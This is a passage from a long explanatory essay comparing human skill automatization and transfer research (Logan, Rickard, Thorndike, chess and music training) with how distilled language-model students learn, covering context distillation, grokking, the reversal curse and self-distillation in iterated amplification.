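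Averaging also changes what the answers mean. The teacher calls a login suspicious only after checking the schedule, but the student may use the same confident wording without having checked anything. If the student always gives its most probable answer, it agrees with the teacher on 70% of nights and raises a false alarm on every night with maintenance.

### When the context comes back

A context that is the same for every question avoids the averaging problem, because the student can learn its effects once. *When Context Returns* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about its own experiments and shows that another problem remains. The paper studies *context distillation*, which trains a model to behave as though a certain text were in its prompt when it isn't. The text was a fixed set of instructions or hints for each task. The student wrote its own answers without the text,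 and training brought its word-by-word probabilities closer to those of a teacher that had the text. This is called *on-policy* training because the student trains on outputs it produced itself.

Wang and colleagues then gave the text back to the trained student. The student got worse in eight of the 14 combinations of models and tasks they tried, whereas a person who has memorized a textbook should do no worse with the book open. The table shows the success rates for five of the 14 combinations.

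| Task and student | Before training, without text | Before training, with text | After training, without text | After training, with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions, Llama-3.2-3B | 60.0% | 73.2% | 74.8% | 65.3% |
| Sokoban (pushing a box through a grid), Qwen3-4B | 5.5% | 43.0% | 51.8% | 40.6% |
| FrozenLake (crossing a grid with holes), Qwen3-4B | 65.6% | 75.8% | 63.8% | 52.6% |
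| FrozenLake, Qwen3-1.7B with Qwen3-4B as teacher | 0.0% | 10.9% | 73.4% | 86.5% |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 75.8% | 78.9% | 77.4% | 78.4% |

On the medical questions, distillation worked as intended when the model answered without the text, but adding the text, which had once improved its answers, now made them worse. The smaller FrozenLake student still benefited from the text, which suggests it had not fully absorbed the hints.

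Wang and colleagues also measured how often the text turned a correct answer into a wrong one. This happened to 15.7% of the Llama model's correct answers on medical questions and 41.2% of Qwen3-4B's wins on FrozenLake. However, the games involved random choices, so a model could win once and lose the next time with the same prompt. Qwen3-4B lost 47.4% of all its games with the text. The changes in overall success rates are therefore more informative for the games. All the results come from single training runs.

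The cause, according to Wang and colleagues, is that training evaluates the student only without the text, so nothing controls how the changed parameters respond when the text returns. Their remedy adds a second term to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{KL}(q_x \,\|\, T_c) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{sg}[q_x] \,\|\, q_{x,c}\big).$$

Here $q_x$ stands for the student's probabilities without the text, $q_{x,c}$ for its probabilities with the text, and $T_c$ for the teacher's. The new term, weighted by β, pulls the student's answers with the text towards its answers without it, and "sg" (stop-gradient) prevents it from pulling the other way. The term needs only one more forward pass per training step.

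This raised the Llama model's score with the text from 65.3% to 75.3% and left its score without the text almost unchanged. In 12 of the 14 combinations, the text turned fewer correct answers into wrong ones, and the average reduction across all 14 was 7.2 percentage points. But the smaller FrozenLake student's success rate with the text fell from 86.5% to 70.1%, because the remedy tied it to answers that were not yet as good. Training the student to match the teacher both with and without the text, which seems a more obvious solution, worked less well on the medical questions, where accuracy with the text collapsed early in training.

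Wang and colleagues cite another 2026 study, by Kaur and colleagues, that found drawbacks even without the text. In that study, models trained by a better-informed teacher performed worse when they had a lot of room to reason.

The results matter for iterated amplification because each student becomes part of the next amplified system. If that system's prompts repeat instructions the student has already absorbed, the student's sub-answers may be worse than its direct answers. Engineers would have to test the student with and without those instructions.

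### Are an amplified system's answers consistent enough?

People can't make a search automatic under varied mapping, but the reason need not apply to a network. A person has everything she needs in front of her during each trial, and the rule (report any character from the memory set) never changes, but practice attaches her responses to particular characters. A network can take in the memory set and the frame together, and each combination always has the same correct answer, so the averaging result does not prevent the network from learning the task. The human experiments therefore need not mean that the prospects for distilling an amplified system are poor, even though the system may split the same question differently on two occasions and its sub-answers may vary.

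Random errors are also less harmful than missing context. Suppose a teacher chooses between two answers and is right 70% of the time, and its errors are independent. The majority of five attempts is right 84% of the time, and the majority of 25 is right about 98% of the time. A student that trains on many of these answers can learn that the correct one is more common and choose it every time. A noisy teacher can therefore produce a student that is more accurate than the teacher is on a single attempt, whereas people in Schneider and Fisk's experiments gained little from mixed practice.

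But majority voting can't replace the maintenance schedule. If engineers keep only the most common answer, as Yu and colleagues did for some tasks, they will label every late-night login in the training data as suspicious. The student's training loss can then fall to zero even though the student is still wrong on 30% of nights.

Much of what an amplified system consults does not create this problem. If it always retrieves the same reference material for a given question, the question determines the context, and a large enough student could in principle learn the result. Sub-answers are similar if H, the person who divides the question, puts everything relevant into each sub-question. For example, "Is this login suspicious?" has no single answer, but adding "given that there is no maintenance tonight" might give it one. The difficult cases are facts that change or that only some users know,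 which have to stay in the student's prompt.

The teacher also changes during training, so it may give a wrong answer at first and a correct one later. A student that trains on both will average them. Engineers can discard the old answers or restart from an earlier copy of the model, but Shiffrin and Schneider's participants could not erase their earlier practice after the swap.

Repeating a question under identical conditions reveals random errors, but not mistakes that occur because H always divides a certain kind of question badly. Engineers can find missing context by asking the same question while varying what the amplified system can look up. If its answers change, the student needs that information too.

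## Stored cases or compiled rules

Children first add single digits by counting, and after enough practice they just know that 6 and 7 make 13. In Anderson's theory, practice has compiled the counting into a rule. A simpler explanation is that the children remember the answer. *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization* (Logan, 1988) extends this idea into a general theory that people perform a task automatically when they rely on remembered solutions.

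### A race between memories

Logan assumes that paying attention to a problem is enough both to store the encounter and to retrieve earlier encounters with the same problem. Memory keeps each encounter separately, as an *instance*. When the problem comes up again, its instances race against each other and against the method the person started with, which Logan calls the algorithm. The first to finish supplies the answer. Practice makes the person faster only by adding instances to the race, since neither the algorithm nor the retrieval of a single instance speeds up.

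The theory had to explain the *power law of practice*, which psychologists had found in tasks from rolling cigars to proving geometry theorems:

$$RT = a + bN^{-c}.$$

RT is the time a person takes, N the number of practice trials, a the shortest time they can reach, b the time that practice can remove, and c the rate of learning. If c is 0.5, four times as much practice halves the difference between RT and a.

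To see why a race produces this curve, suppose that the retrieval time of a single instance follows a *Weibull distribution*. The probability that retrieval takes longer than t is then $e^{-(t/s)^k}$, where s sets the scale and k the shape. For k between 1 and about 3.6, the distribution resembles measured response times, with few very fast responses and a long tail of slow ones. The fastest of N independent instances takes longer than t only if all N of them do, so

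$$P(T_{\min} > t) = \left(e^{-(t/s)^k}\right)^N = \exp\left[-\left(\frac{t}{s\,N^{-1/k}}\right)^k\right].$$

This is the original distribution with the scale s replaced by $sN^{-1/k}$, so the mean retrieval time falls as $N^{-1/k}$. With k = 2, a hundred encounters cut the mean to a tenth of its initial value, and 10,000 encounters cut it to a hundredth. The gains diminish because a new instance is less likely to beat the fastest one as the fastest time drops.

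*Shapes of Reaction-Time Distributions and Shapes of Learning Curves* (Logan, 1992) explains why the Weibull is a natural choice. Under fairly general conditions, the fastest of many samples from a distribution of positive times approximately follows a Weibull distribution, whatever the original distribution.

Practice shrinks the whole distribution of response times by the same factor, so the standard deviation should fall with the same exponent as the mean. According to Logan, no other theory of skill predicted this. The derivation also makes c equal to 1/k, so the shape of the distribution should predict the shape of the learning curve. Logan mostly confirmed these predictions in 12 data sets from two experiments.

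The algorithm soon loses most races against stored instances. In the simplest version, where k = 1 and the algorithm is on average as fast as one instance, it wins with probability 1/(N + 1) after N encounters, or one time in ten after nine. In simulations with more realistic times, it won an average of only 16% of races after 32 presentations.

### Counting through the alphabet

Logan tested the theory by asking people to judge whether equations such as H + 3 = K were true. At first they counted through the alphabet (I, J, K), which typically adds 400 to 500 milliseconds per count. Each participant practised 80 equations, made from ten letters in one half of the alphabet and the numbers 2 to 5, and saw each equation 72 times over 12 sessions. By the end, they answered almost as quickly when the number was 5 as when it was 2, which suggests that they had stopped counting.

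In a thirteenth session, after 5,760 practice trials, participants had to judge equations from the other half of the alphabet. They became much slower, and each count again added about 400 milliseconds, about as much as it does for beginners.

This result counts against any theory in which practice makes a general procedure faster. It does not rule out compilation, because the later version by Taatgen and Anderson also produces shortcuts for particular cases. A rule that produces the answer "true" for H + 3 = K is hard to distinguish from a memory of having given that answer.

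The means and standard deviations fell with the same exponent for equations that added 2, 3 or 4, but the fit was poor for equations that added 5. Learning suddenly sped up for the latter after about 24 presentations. Several participants said they had deliberately memorized these equations because they were the hardest. When Logan tried the task himself, he remembered E + 5 = J by thinking of the psychologist E. J. Gibson.

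Learning would also be specific to practised items if each repetition strengthened a single association, so Logan used inconsistent practice to look for separate memories. People saw strings of letters up to 16 times. Some always decided whether the string was a word, while others alternated between that question and whether it was pronounceable. Among people who began with the word question, those who alternated sped up less, but they later estimated how often each string had appeared just as accurately as the others. They had apparently stored encounters that did not help them respond. This fits the failure of varied practice in the search experiments, where people may also have remembered earlier trials but been unable to use them. Logan accepts, however, that memory could hold both separate records and an overall strength.

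### One strategy at a time

Rickard (1997), in *Bending the Power Law*, agreed that people come to remember answers but rejected the idea that remembering and calculating race each other. He argued that a person cannot complete two retrievals from memory at once, and that each step of a calculation is a retrieval, so on any one trial the person either calculates or remembers. Practice strengthens a single record of each problem until direct retrieval beats the first step of the calculation.

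Rickard invented an operation for his main experiment. To work out 4 # 17, participants subtracted 4 from 17, added 1, and added the result to 17, which gives 31. Eighteen students practised 12 problems 90 times each, and on a third of the trials they reported whether they had calculated or remembered the answer. They switched to memory one problem at a time, and by about the 60th exposure they remembered nearly all the answers. For 41% of the problems, the change was abrupt, and students never reported calculating the answer again after they first remembered it.

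The overall times did not follow a power function, but when Rickard separated the trials by strategy, the times for calculating and for remembering each did. One of the 19 students kept calculating throughout, and his times followed a single power function. He was one of the fastest at the start and the slowest at the end. Contrary to Logan's prediction, the mean time also fell faster than the standard deviation for 16 of the 18 students who switched from calculating to remembering.

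Rickard's second experiment, which used alphabet arithmetic with the numbers 3, 5 and 7, tests the race more directly. In Logan's simulations, memory overtakes a slow algorithm sooner than a fast one, so people should start remembering the answers to problems with 7 earlier than the answers to problems with 3. Rickard's theory predicts no difference, because retrieval competes only with the first step of counting, however many steps follow. Over the whole experiment, participants reported remembering on nearly equal shares of trials with 3, 5 and 7 (79.4%, 79.1% and 79.9%), which favours Rickard's theory.

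Compton and Logan (1991) had found some support for the race by asking people what they did. After selected trials of alphabet arithmetic, participants said they had counted on 20%, remembered on 56%, and done both at once on 24%. Reports of doing both were most common midway through the shift from counting to remembering, and response times on those trials fell between those for counting and remembering. But in a follow-up with more detailed options, only 9% of reports described doing both at once, and about half the participants never reported it. Rickard suspects that people chose "both" when they could not tell what they had done. The intermediate times do not rule this out, because a mixture of counting trials and remembering trials would also have an intermediate average.

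Neither theory fully explains how Rickard's students improved. At the start, they took about 13 seconds per problem. Just before the shift, they took about 3.6 seconds on practised problems they were still calculating. At the end, they took about 8 seconds on new problems. Practice had therefore made the method itself faster, especially for familiar problems. Rickard suggests that part of the general gain came from no longer having to consult the instruction sheet. The students still got 28% of the new problems wrong, compared with 2% of the practised ones.

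### Does averaging create the power law?

Most evidence for the power law comes from times averaged over people or problems. Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort (2000), in *The Power Law Repealed*, argued that averaging had produced the law. They fitted curves to 7,910 separate learning series from 475 people in 24 experiments. In every set of unaveraged data, an exponential curve fitted better than a power function.

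On an exponential curve, each trial removes the same share of the time that practice can still remove. On a power curve that share keeps shrinking, roughly as c/N. Averaging can turn the first kind of curve into the second, because items that people learn quickly soon have nothing left to gain, and only the slow ones still affect the average. If learning rates λ vary according to a gamma distribution with parameters α and β, the average is exactly a power function:

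$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\lambda N}\right] = \left(1 + \frac{N}{\beta}\right)^{-\alpha}.$$

Rickard had also considered averaging, and pointed out that if every item follows a power function, averaging the logarithms of the times preserves that form. So averaging need not hide a power law, but his point does not answer the objection that averaging can create one.

The finding is a problem for Logan, who derived the power function for one person's memories of one item. It also affects Rickard's model, which predicts a power function for each item within each strategy. It does not undermine the evidence that people shift from calculating to remembering, which comes from their reports and their performance on new items.

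### Rules and cases together

Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997), in *Role of Examples and Rules in the Acquisition of a Cognitive Skill*, designed a task that could reveal both kinds of learning. Participants memorized eight facts, such as that skydiving took place on Saturday at 5 p.m. and Monday at 4 p.m. They then learned that each fact illustrated a rule for its sport. For skydiving, the second time was two days later and one hour earlier than the first. Over four or five days, participants worked out the second time from the first, or the first from the second.

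For each sport, people practised mainly in one direction. A production rule works only in the direction a person has practised, whereas a stated rule can be used in both. A remembered case helps only when the same times come up again. After about 50 applications of a rule, people were faster in the practised direction even for new times, which suggests that they had formed production rules. They were also faster on times they had seen often, which suggests that they were remembering cases too. Both effects were modest. On the last day of the second experiment, people took about 6.3 seconds on repeated problems and 6.8 on new ones, and they were about 0.3 seconds faster in the practised direction.

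By then, participants could not recall 37% of the original facts, yet they made errors only 3% of the time when applying the rules. Anderson and colleagues conclude that people use four overlapping methods: reasoning by analogy from a memorized example, applying a stated rule, using a production rule, and retrieving an answer to the same problem.

The third experiment shows how the choice of practice problems affects what people learn. One group practised each rule on only two problems, another saw new times on every trial, and a third had an equal mixture of both. When everyone then solved new problems, the first group took 11.2 seconds on average, the second 9.6 and the third 9.0. The first group also made more errors, though that difference could have been due to chance. During practice, however, people in the mixed group sometimes gave the answer to a repeated problem when they saw a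 new one.

The test of direction is less decisive than it looks, because people can sometimes use stored answers in only one direction. Rickard's students practised problems such as 4 # 17 = __ until they remembered the answers, but when they saw 4 # __ = 31, they did little better than on new problems. Anderson and colleagues' participants had begun by memorizing both times together, which may be why their stored cases worked both ways. A student model usually trains only on going from question to answer, which is closer to how Rickard's students practised.

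### What a trained network keeps

Training combines the effects of all examples in the same parameters, so a network has no separate memories that could race to produce an answer. It computes each direct answer in the same way whether or not it has seen the question before, but its answers can still depend on particular examples to varying degrees.

In an early demonstration, reported in *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on half of all possible division problems on a 97-hour clock. It answered these almost perfectly within 1,000 updates to its parameters, but needed close to a million to do as well on the other half. This delayed success on new problems became known as *grokking*.

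*Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examined a network that had learned to add on a clock with 113 hours. The network represented numbers as rotations around a circle and combined them with trigonometric identities, a procedure that works for any pair of numbers. This procedure had developed gradually while the network still relied on memorized answers. Training then removed the memorized answers, because it penalized large parameter values and the general procedure worked with smaller ones.

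Logan's participants moved in the opposite direction, from a procedure to stored cases. They already knew how to count, and remembering an answer saved them work. The network started with only examples, and looking up an answer takes it no less computation than working one out. Distillation also gives the student answers without the method behind them, so the student's position is closer to the network's. The prospects for distillation are therefore somewhat better than the human experiments suggest, provided training continues long enough and covers enough different cases to favour a general method.

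In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues traced how several large language models do arithmetic and found what they called a "bag of heuristics", rather than a general algorithm or a store of memorized answers. One neuron might respond when the answer lies in a certain range, and another when a number fits a certain pattern. Each neuron makes some answers more likely, and the correct answer usually gets the most total support.

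*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports a more organized mixture in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the approximate size of the sum. Another part had in effect stored the fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together they gave 95. The model also used this stored fact outside arithmetic problems, such as when it predicted the year of a journal volume. It therefore used small stored cases as parts of a more general method. Logan describes something similar in children, who learn to rework harder sums so that they can recall the parts from memory.

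How much a network can store depends on its size. In *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter by training models on random data, which contain no pattern to learn. Models trained on ordinary text memorized until they ran out of capacity, then began to generalize. At 3.6 bits per parameter, GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters, could store about 450 million bits. There are about 8 × 10¹⁷ pairs of nine-digit numbers, so the version that Deng and colleagues trained to multiply them cannot have been looking up the products.

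A network that does not rely on stored answers may still not have learned a correct procedure. The clock-counting networks of Tsilivis and colleagues had learned something more general than a list of cases but less general than the rule, and they did much worse on unusual totals.

### Tests that separate them

The usual way to test a network is to set aside a random sample of questions before training. A network that has only stored cases will fail on these, but one that has learned heuristics for typical questions will pass, just as if it had learned the general rule. To detect such heuristics, engineers have to leave a whole region out of training, such as all sums within a certain range, and then test the network there.

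| Test | Store of cases | Heuristics | General procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions of the usual kind | Fails | Usually passes | Passes |
| Familiar elements in a region left out of training | Fails | Often fails | Passes |
| Training questions that had deliberately wrong answers | Gives the wrong answers | Varies | Gives the right answers |

The third test uses a few training questions whose given answers were wrong, rather than held-out questions. A model that only stored the answers will repeat the errors, while one that only learned a procedure from the other answers will correct them. The test separates these extremes well, but a large network may learn the procedure and also memorize the exceptions, so it works best together with the other tests.

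A fair test leaves certain combinations out of the training data but keeps their elements in. Logan's participants already knew the whole alphabet when they switched to the other half of it, so their difficulty showed that they had not become faster at counting. A network that has never seen the letter T cannot have learned where it falls in the alphabet, so its failure on T + 2 would not show whether it can count. The opposite mistake is to leave related questions in the training data. If a network trains on 36 + 59 and the test includes 59 + 36, it can reuse the stored answer by ignoring the order of the numbers, so engineers should keep both versions out of the training data.

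Response times showed how Logan's participants were working, because each step of counting took extra time. They can't show this for a network that answers in a single pass, but its accuracy may. If accuracy on new questions falls steadily as the number of steps increases, the network probably has not learned a method that works for any number of steps.

The table-lookup example shows why engineers need such tests after each round. If the table never changes, each round adds only 64 questions, one for each starting number, so after 20 rounds a student could have stored every answer. For that table, storing answers works better than any procedure it could learn. But a student that did this would fail when given a new table in its prompt, and no test on the old table could have revealed this.

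## How far a practiced skill carries over to new tasks

The answers a student model has stored for one lookup table do not help it with another. People usually keep some of their skill when a task changes, and psychologists have tried for more than a century to predict how much. They use the term *transfer* for the effect that training on one task has on performance in another.

### Shared elements

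Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, had four people practise judging the areas of rectangles between 10 and 100 square centimetres, and tested them before and after on other shapes, such as triangles. They improved less on these shapes than on rectangles. Even with rectangles, someone might judge one area well and an area one square centimetre larger much worse, and chance could not explain all of these differences in accuracy. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practising one task improves another only where the two share *identical elements*, such as a remembered standard size or a habit of correcting for one's usual error.

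They never defined exactly what an element was. In the 1980s, Singley and Anderson proposed that the elements are production rules, which makes it possible to calculate how much should transfer from task A to task B:

$$\text{predicted transfer} = \frac{\text{rules of B already learned in A}}{\text{all rules of B}}.$$

If a new text editor requires 50 rules and the user already learned 30 of them on the old one, the predicted transfer is 60%. Two skills can rely on the same fact but share no rules. In LISP, for example, the function *car* returns the first item of a list. People use one rule to work out what code containing *car* will return, and another to write *car* when a program needs the first item. The rules have different conditions and actions, so the predicted transfer is zero. Anderson and colleagues review two tests of this prediction. In both, people were better at the skill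 they had practised, but in one test some of it transferred to the other skill. The theory allows for this if people still remember the fact behind both rules.

To compare such predictions with data, one can divide the time that training on A saves on B by the time that practice on B itself would save. Suppose a beginner takes 100 seconds per correction in the editor Emacs and a practised user takes 50. If someone trained on another editor takes 68.5 seconds, the transfer is 31.5/50, or 63%. *PRIMs Cognitive Architecture* gives this percentage for people who switched from a line-by-line editor to Emacs, which displays a full screen of text. Singley and Anderson's models could not fully explain a figure this high. PRIMs, a later theory by Taatgen, fits the editor data better. It breaks rules into smaller operations that very different tasks can share, so it also predicts some transfer between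 such tasks.

### Eighty digits and seven consonants

One undergraduate's memory training shows how narrow a skill can be. *Skilled Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1980) describes how SF, a student of average memory, practised recalling random digits read aloud at one per second. The sequence grew by one digit after each correct answer and shrank by one after each mistake. Over two years and more than 250 hours of practice, his digit span rose from 7 to about 80, but his span for random consonants stayed at about 7.

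On the fourth day, SF said he had reached his limit, but on the fifth his digit span jumped and he reported a new method. He was a good long-distance runner and had begun to turn digits into running times, so 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. When digits could not be a time, he used ages or dates, so 896 became the age of a very old man, 89.6. After 100 sessions, he was coding 95% of the digits this way. Another participant, who never found a method of this kind, hardly improved.

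SF had learned to use his knowledge of running to store digits in long-term memory, but that knowledge didn't help him with consonants. The skill did carry over to another task with digits. After about six months, he could memorize a table of 50 digits as quickly as two famous memory experts.

He was only one person, but a larger experiment also found narrow gains. In *Can short-term memory be trained?*, Norris, Hall and Gathercole (2019) gave people 20 sessions of practice at recalling digits they had seen. The participants improved at this, but not at recalling digits they heard or letters they saw.

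### Chess lessons, music lessons and general ability

Many schools and companies offer training that they hope will improve thinking in general, an effect called *far transfer*. Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet have combined the results of many studies of it. They express each effect in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's scores usually vary. An effect of 0.2 means that the trained group improved more than the comparison group by a fifth of a standard deviation.

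*Do the Benefits of Chess Instruction Transfer to Academic and Cognitive Skills?* (2016) reports an average effect of 0.34 for chess lessons. However, very few of the studies gave the comparison group another new activity, so the gain might have come from the children's excitement or extra attention from teachers. The music studies allow a better comparison. *Cognitive and Academic Benefits of Music Training with Children* (2020) reports an effect of about 0.2 in studies that neither assigned children at random nor gave the comparison group an alternative activity. The effect was close to zero once Sala and Gobet accounted for the quality of the study design. Their 2017 review of memory training in children found an effect of 0.46 on similar memory tasks and 0.12 on other abilities.

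These results count against strong claims for far transfer, including the more optimistic predictions of PRIMs. But training can be designed to widen transfer. In 1908 Charles Judd described an experiment in which two groups of boys threw darts at an underwater target. One group had learned how water bends light. Both groups did equally well at the first depth, but when Judd moved the target nearer the surface, the boys who knew the principle adapted much faster. A 1941 replication found a smaller advantage.

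Varied practice can have a similar effect. Kerr and Booth reported in 1978 that children who had practised throwing beanbags from two and four feet were more accurate at three feet than children who had practised only at that distance. In the sports-times experiment described earlier, people who had practised on changing problems solved new ones faster than people who had practised on just two.

The theory of identical elements can explain these exceptions if a principle that applies at both depths counts as an element the two tasks share. But counting principles as elements makes the theory harder to test, unless researchers specify the elements before they see how much transfers.

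### Using a rule backwards

Reversing the direction in which people use a rule is a demanding test of transfer because the facts stay the same. Anderson and Fincham introduced the sports-times task in 1994 and found that after people had practiced a rule in one direction for 40 or more trials, they were slower and less accurate when using it in the other, as compilation predicts.

People can sometimes use stored cases in reverse. In a study by Rabinowitz and Goldberg that Anderson and colleagues describe, people who had practised a few problems such as D + 3 = G were also quick at G − 3. But Rickard's students could hardly use their stored answers in reverse. People who lack a shortcut in one direction can still work out the answer from the stated rule.

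### The reversal curse

Language models failed this test far more completely. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on invented facts, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*." Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, either all with the name first or all with the description first. When new questions gave the description and asked for the name, the model answered correctly 96.7% of the time if the description had come first in training, but never if the name had. In the latter case, it gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

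The training data also contained other facts in both orders, which might have taught the model that such statements are reversible, but this did not help. Berglund and colleagues suggest that training on "A is B" changes what the model predicts after A but does not reward it for predicting A after B. The difficulty is specific to facts learned in training, since a model such as GPT-4 can easily reverse a statement that is in its prompt. People also find some things harder to recite backwards, such as the alphabet, but Berglund and colleagues know of no human failure this stark.

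"The Reversal Curse" reports a milder asymmetry in facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers did not know which orders of the names GPT-4 had seen in training.

Researchers have since found several ways to reduce the reversal curse, the most direct being to train on both orders. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which greatly improved the models' answers to reversed questions. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), a controlled study, found that forward and reverse accuracy became almost equal when the training data contained both orders. It attributes the curse to the order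 of words in training rather than a failure to understand inverse relations.

A subtler method trains the model on statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice" instead of the reversed facts. These statements contain no information about whom Alice married, but in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026), adding them raised a small model's success on reversed questions from near zero to as much as 50%.

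Their explanation relies on the tendency of training to find simple solutions. In a version reduced to one couple, let the columns of a matrix stand for the name in the question (Alice, then Bob) and the rows for the name in the answer. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" fixes the lower left entry at 1, and x is the untrained link from Bob to Alice:

$$W_{\text{fact only}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & x \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{\text{with identities}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & x \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

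In the one-layer network that Ma and colleagues analyse, training favours a small *nuclear norm*, a measure of how complex a matrix is. For the first matrix, this norm is 1 + |x|, which is smallest at x = 0, so the model learns no link back. For the second, it is $\sqrt{4 + (1-x)^2}$ for x up to 1 and larger beyond that, so it is smallest at x = 1, a solution that includes the link. Real models are far more complicated, and the 50% success rate shows the method only partly solves the problem in them.

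A model that answers reversed questions correctly may still not have connected the two directions of a fact. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) studied training methods that hide words in a sentence and make the model fill them in. On reversed questions about invented celebrities, one such method reached 86.4% accuracy and another 45.0%, while ordinary training stayed near zero. Accuracy fell to zero when the name the question asked for was never hidden during training.

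They then compared the models' internal activity for a fact and its reverse. The two were far apart, and a simple classifier could not reliably distinguish a fact and its reverse from other pairs of facts. The models seem to have stored the two separately, although the classifier could have missed a more complicated connection. Berglund and colleagues cite earlier work in which editing a fact inside a model did not carry over to the reverse direction, so updating a fact that has changed might leave the old answer in place when the question is reversed.

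The gap has shrunk in larger models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Of the facts that GPT-5 could reproduce in their original context, it recalled 82.9% when the question followed the original order and 74% when the question reversed that order. No model did clearly worse on reversed questions when they were multiple-choice, so the models could recognize answers that they failed to produce. Letting GPT-5 reason before answering reduced the gap from nine points to two.

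These figures are not directly comparable with those for GPT-4, and many of the facts probably appear in both orders in the training data. They show that the curse now has little effect on large models when the facts are well documented. They are weaker evidence about facts a model has seen in only one order, which is the normal case in distillation because the student trains on questions followed by answers. A student that has learned to answer without written steps also loses the reasoning that nearly closed GPT-5's gap. However, the amplified system can also answer reversed questions, so engineers who anticipate these questions can add them to the training data.

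### Better at the trained problems, worse at others

Training can also damage performance on related problems. In *self-distillation*, the teacher is a copy of the student that is given extra information, often a correct solution. The student trains on attempts it generated without the solution, as in the earlier experiments on context distillation.

Jukić and Titov (2026), in *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization*, trained the open model Qwen3-8B in this way on competition mathematics. They tested it on unused problems from the same collection, four other sets of mathematics problems, and programming. The table gives average accuracy over ten runs.

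| Training | Same collection | Other mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 51.9% | 46.6% |
| Standard self-distillation | 84.1% | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on correct answers | 80.9% | 53.6% | 47.3% |
| Jukić and Titov's method | 82.7% | 60.5% | 48.5% |

An engineer who tested the second model only on the first kind of problem would see a gain of almost 23 points but miss the eight-point loss.

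*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) traces such losses to reasoning that becomes shorter and more confident. On 100 hard problems, a model working without help wrote about 13,000 tokens per answer and used words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" 182 times. With a full solution in its prompt, it wrote about 1,900 tokens and used such words nine times. That confidence is justified when the model has the solution, but the student learns to write the same way without it.

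They trained one copy of the model on 800 correct unaided answers and another on 800 correct solution-guided answers to test whether the style itself does harm. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the original model scored 54.8%, the copy trained on unaided answers 51.0%, and the copy trained on solution-guided answers 20.2%. They also penalized the model for using ten words that express doubt during ordinary reinforcement learning. Answers became shorter and scores fell, though less than under self-distillation. Suppressing doubt therefore seems to be one cause of the decline, but perhaps not the only one.

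In chemistry, self-distillation had raised scores quickly and shortened the answers, but Kim and colleagues point out that the training and test questions were of the same six main types only. When they varied the number of mathematics problems in training, self-distillation produced fast learning with up to 128 problems but fell behind reinforcement learning with 512. It hurt performance on unfamiliar problems most when the training sets were smallest. A model can apparently solve familiar problems without expressing doubt, but needs to express it to catch its mistakes on unfamiliar ones.

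*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) includes two controls that help identify why self-distillation can harm a model. A small Qwen model averaged 37.2% on three mathematics competitions. Distillation from a larger teacher without the solutions raised this to 39.2%, but the same teacher with the solutions lowered it to 35.0%, so the harm came from giving the teacher the solutions rather than from distillation itself. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens per answer, self-distilled models did about as well as the original models or better. They fell behind mainly at 32,000 tokens or more, where the original models had room to find and correct their mistakes.

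The harm can be avoided and need not be permanent. Standard training pushes the student hard towards any word the teacher gives a high probability, even if the student gives it a very low one. Jukić and Titov instead weight each word by $\sqrt{pq}$, where p is the student's probability for it and q the teacher's. If the teacher gives a word 90% and the student 1%, the weight is about 0.09, and it rises to 0.67 once the student gives the word 50%. They also penalize the student for moving too far from a recent copy of itself. With both changes, accuracy on the other mathematics problems rose instead of falling.

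Iterated amplification may be more exposed to this problem than a single round of training, because each student becomes part of the next teacher. Kim and colleagues got worse results when they updated the teacher along with the student, because a more confident student became a more confident teacher. Although an amplified system does not start with the solution, its student can still copy its confidence without the grounds for it, as in the suspicious login example.

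### What to test before speaking of understanding

A student model that understands a conclusion should also be able to use it in ways it did not practice in training. Reversed questions are an easy way to test this, if the reversal is valid. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that swapping the two halves of a sentence does not always produce a true statement. "Paris is a city" does not make "Paris" the right answer to "What is a city?", so a model that reverses every statement understands no more than one that reverses none. Engineers also need to keep the reversed form of the tested facts out of the training data. If they use both open-ended and multiple-choice questions, they can distinguish a student that lacks the connection from one that only fails to recall it.

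A harder test changes a problem's surface details but keeps the principle, as Judd did when he moved the target. In the earlier suspicious login example, engineers could describe a different network, or ask which change to the log would make the same login harmless. They could also correct one fact and see whether the student's answers to related questions change with it. The tests should also include sequences outside the trained range, where the clock-counting networks failed.

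Given the results on self-distillation, engineers should compare the student with the model it came from as well as with its teacher, using problems from other sources and letting each model reason at length. They should include some problems where the obvious first step is wrong, because a student that no longer expresses doubt about its work may still do well on the rest.

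## Training conclusions and instructions into the weights

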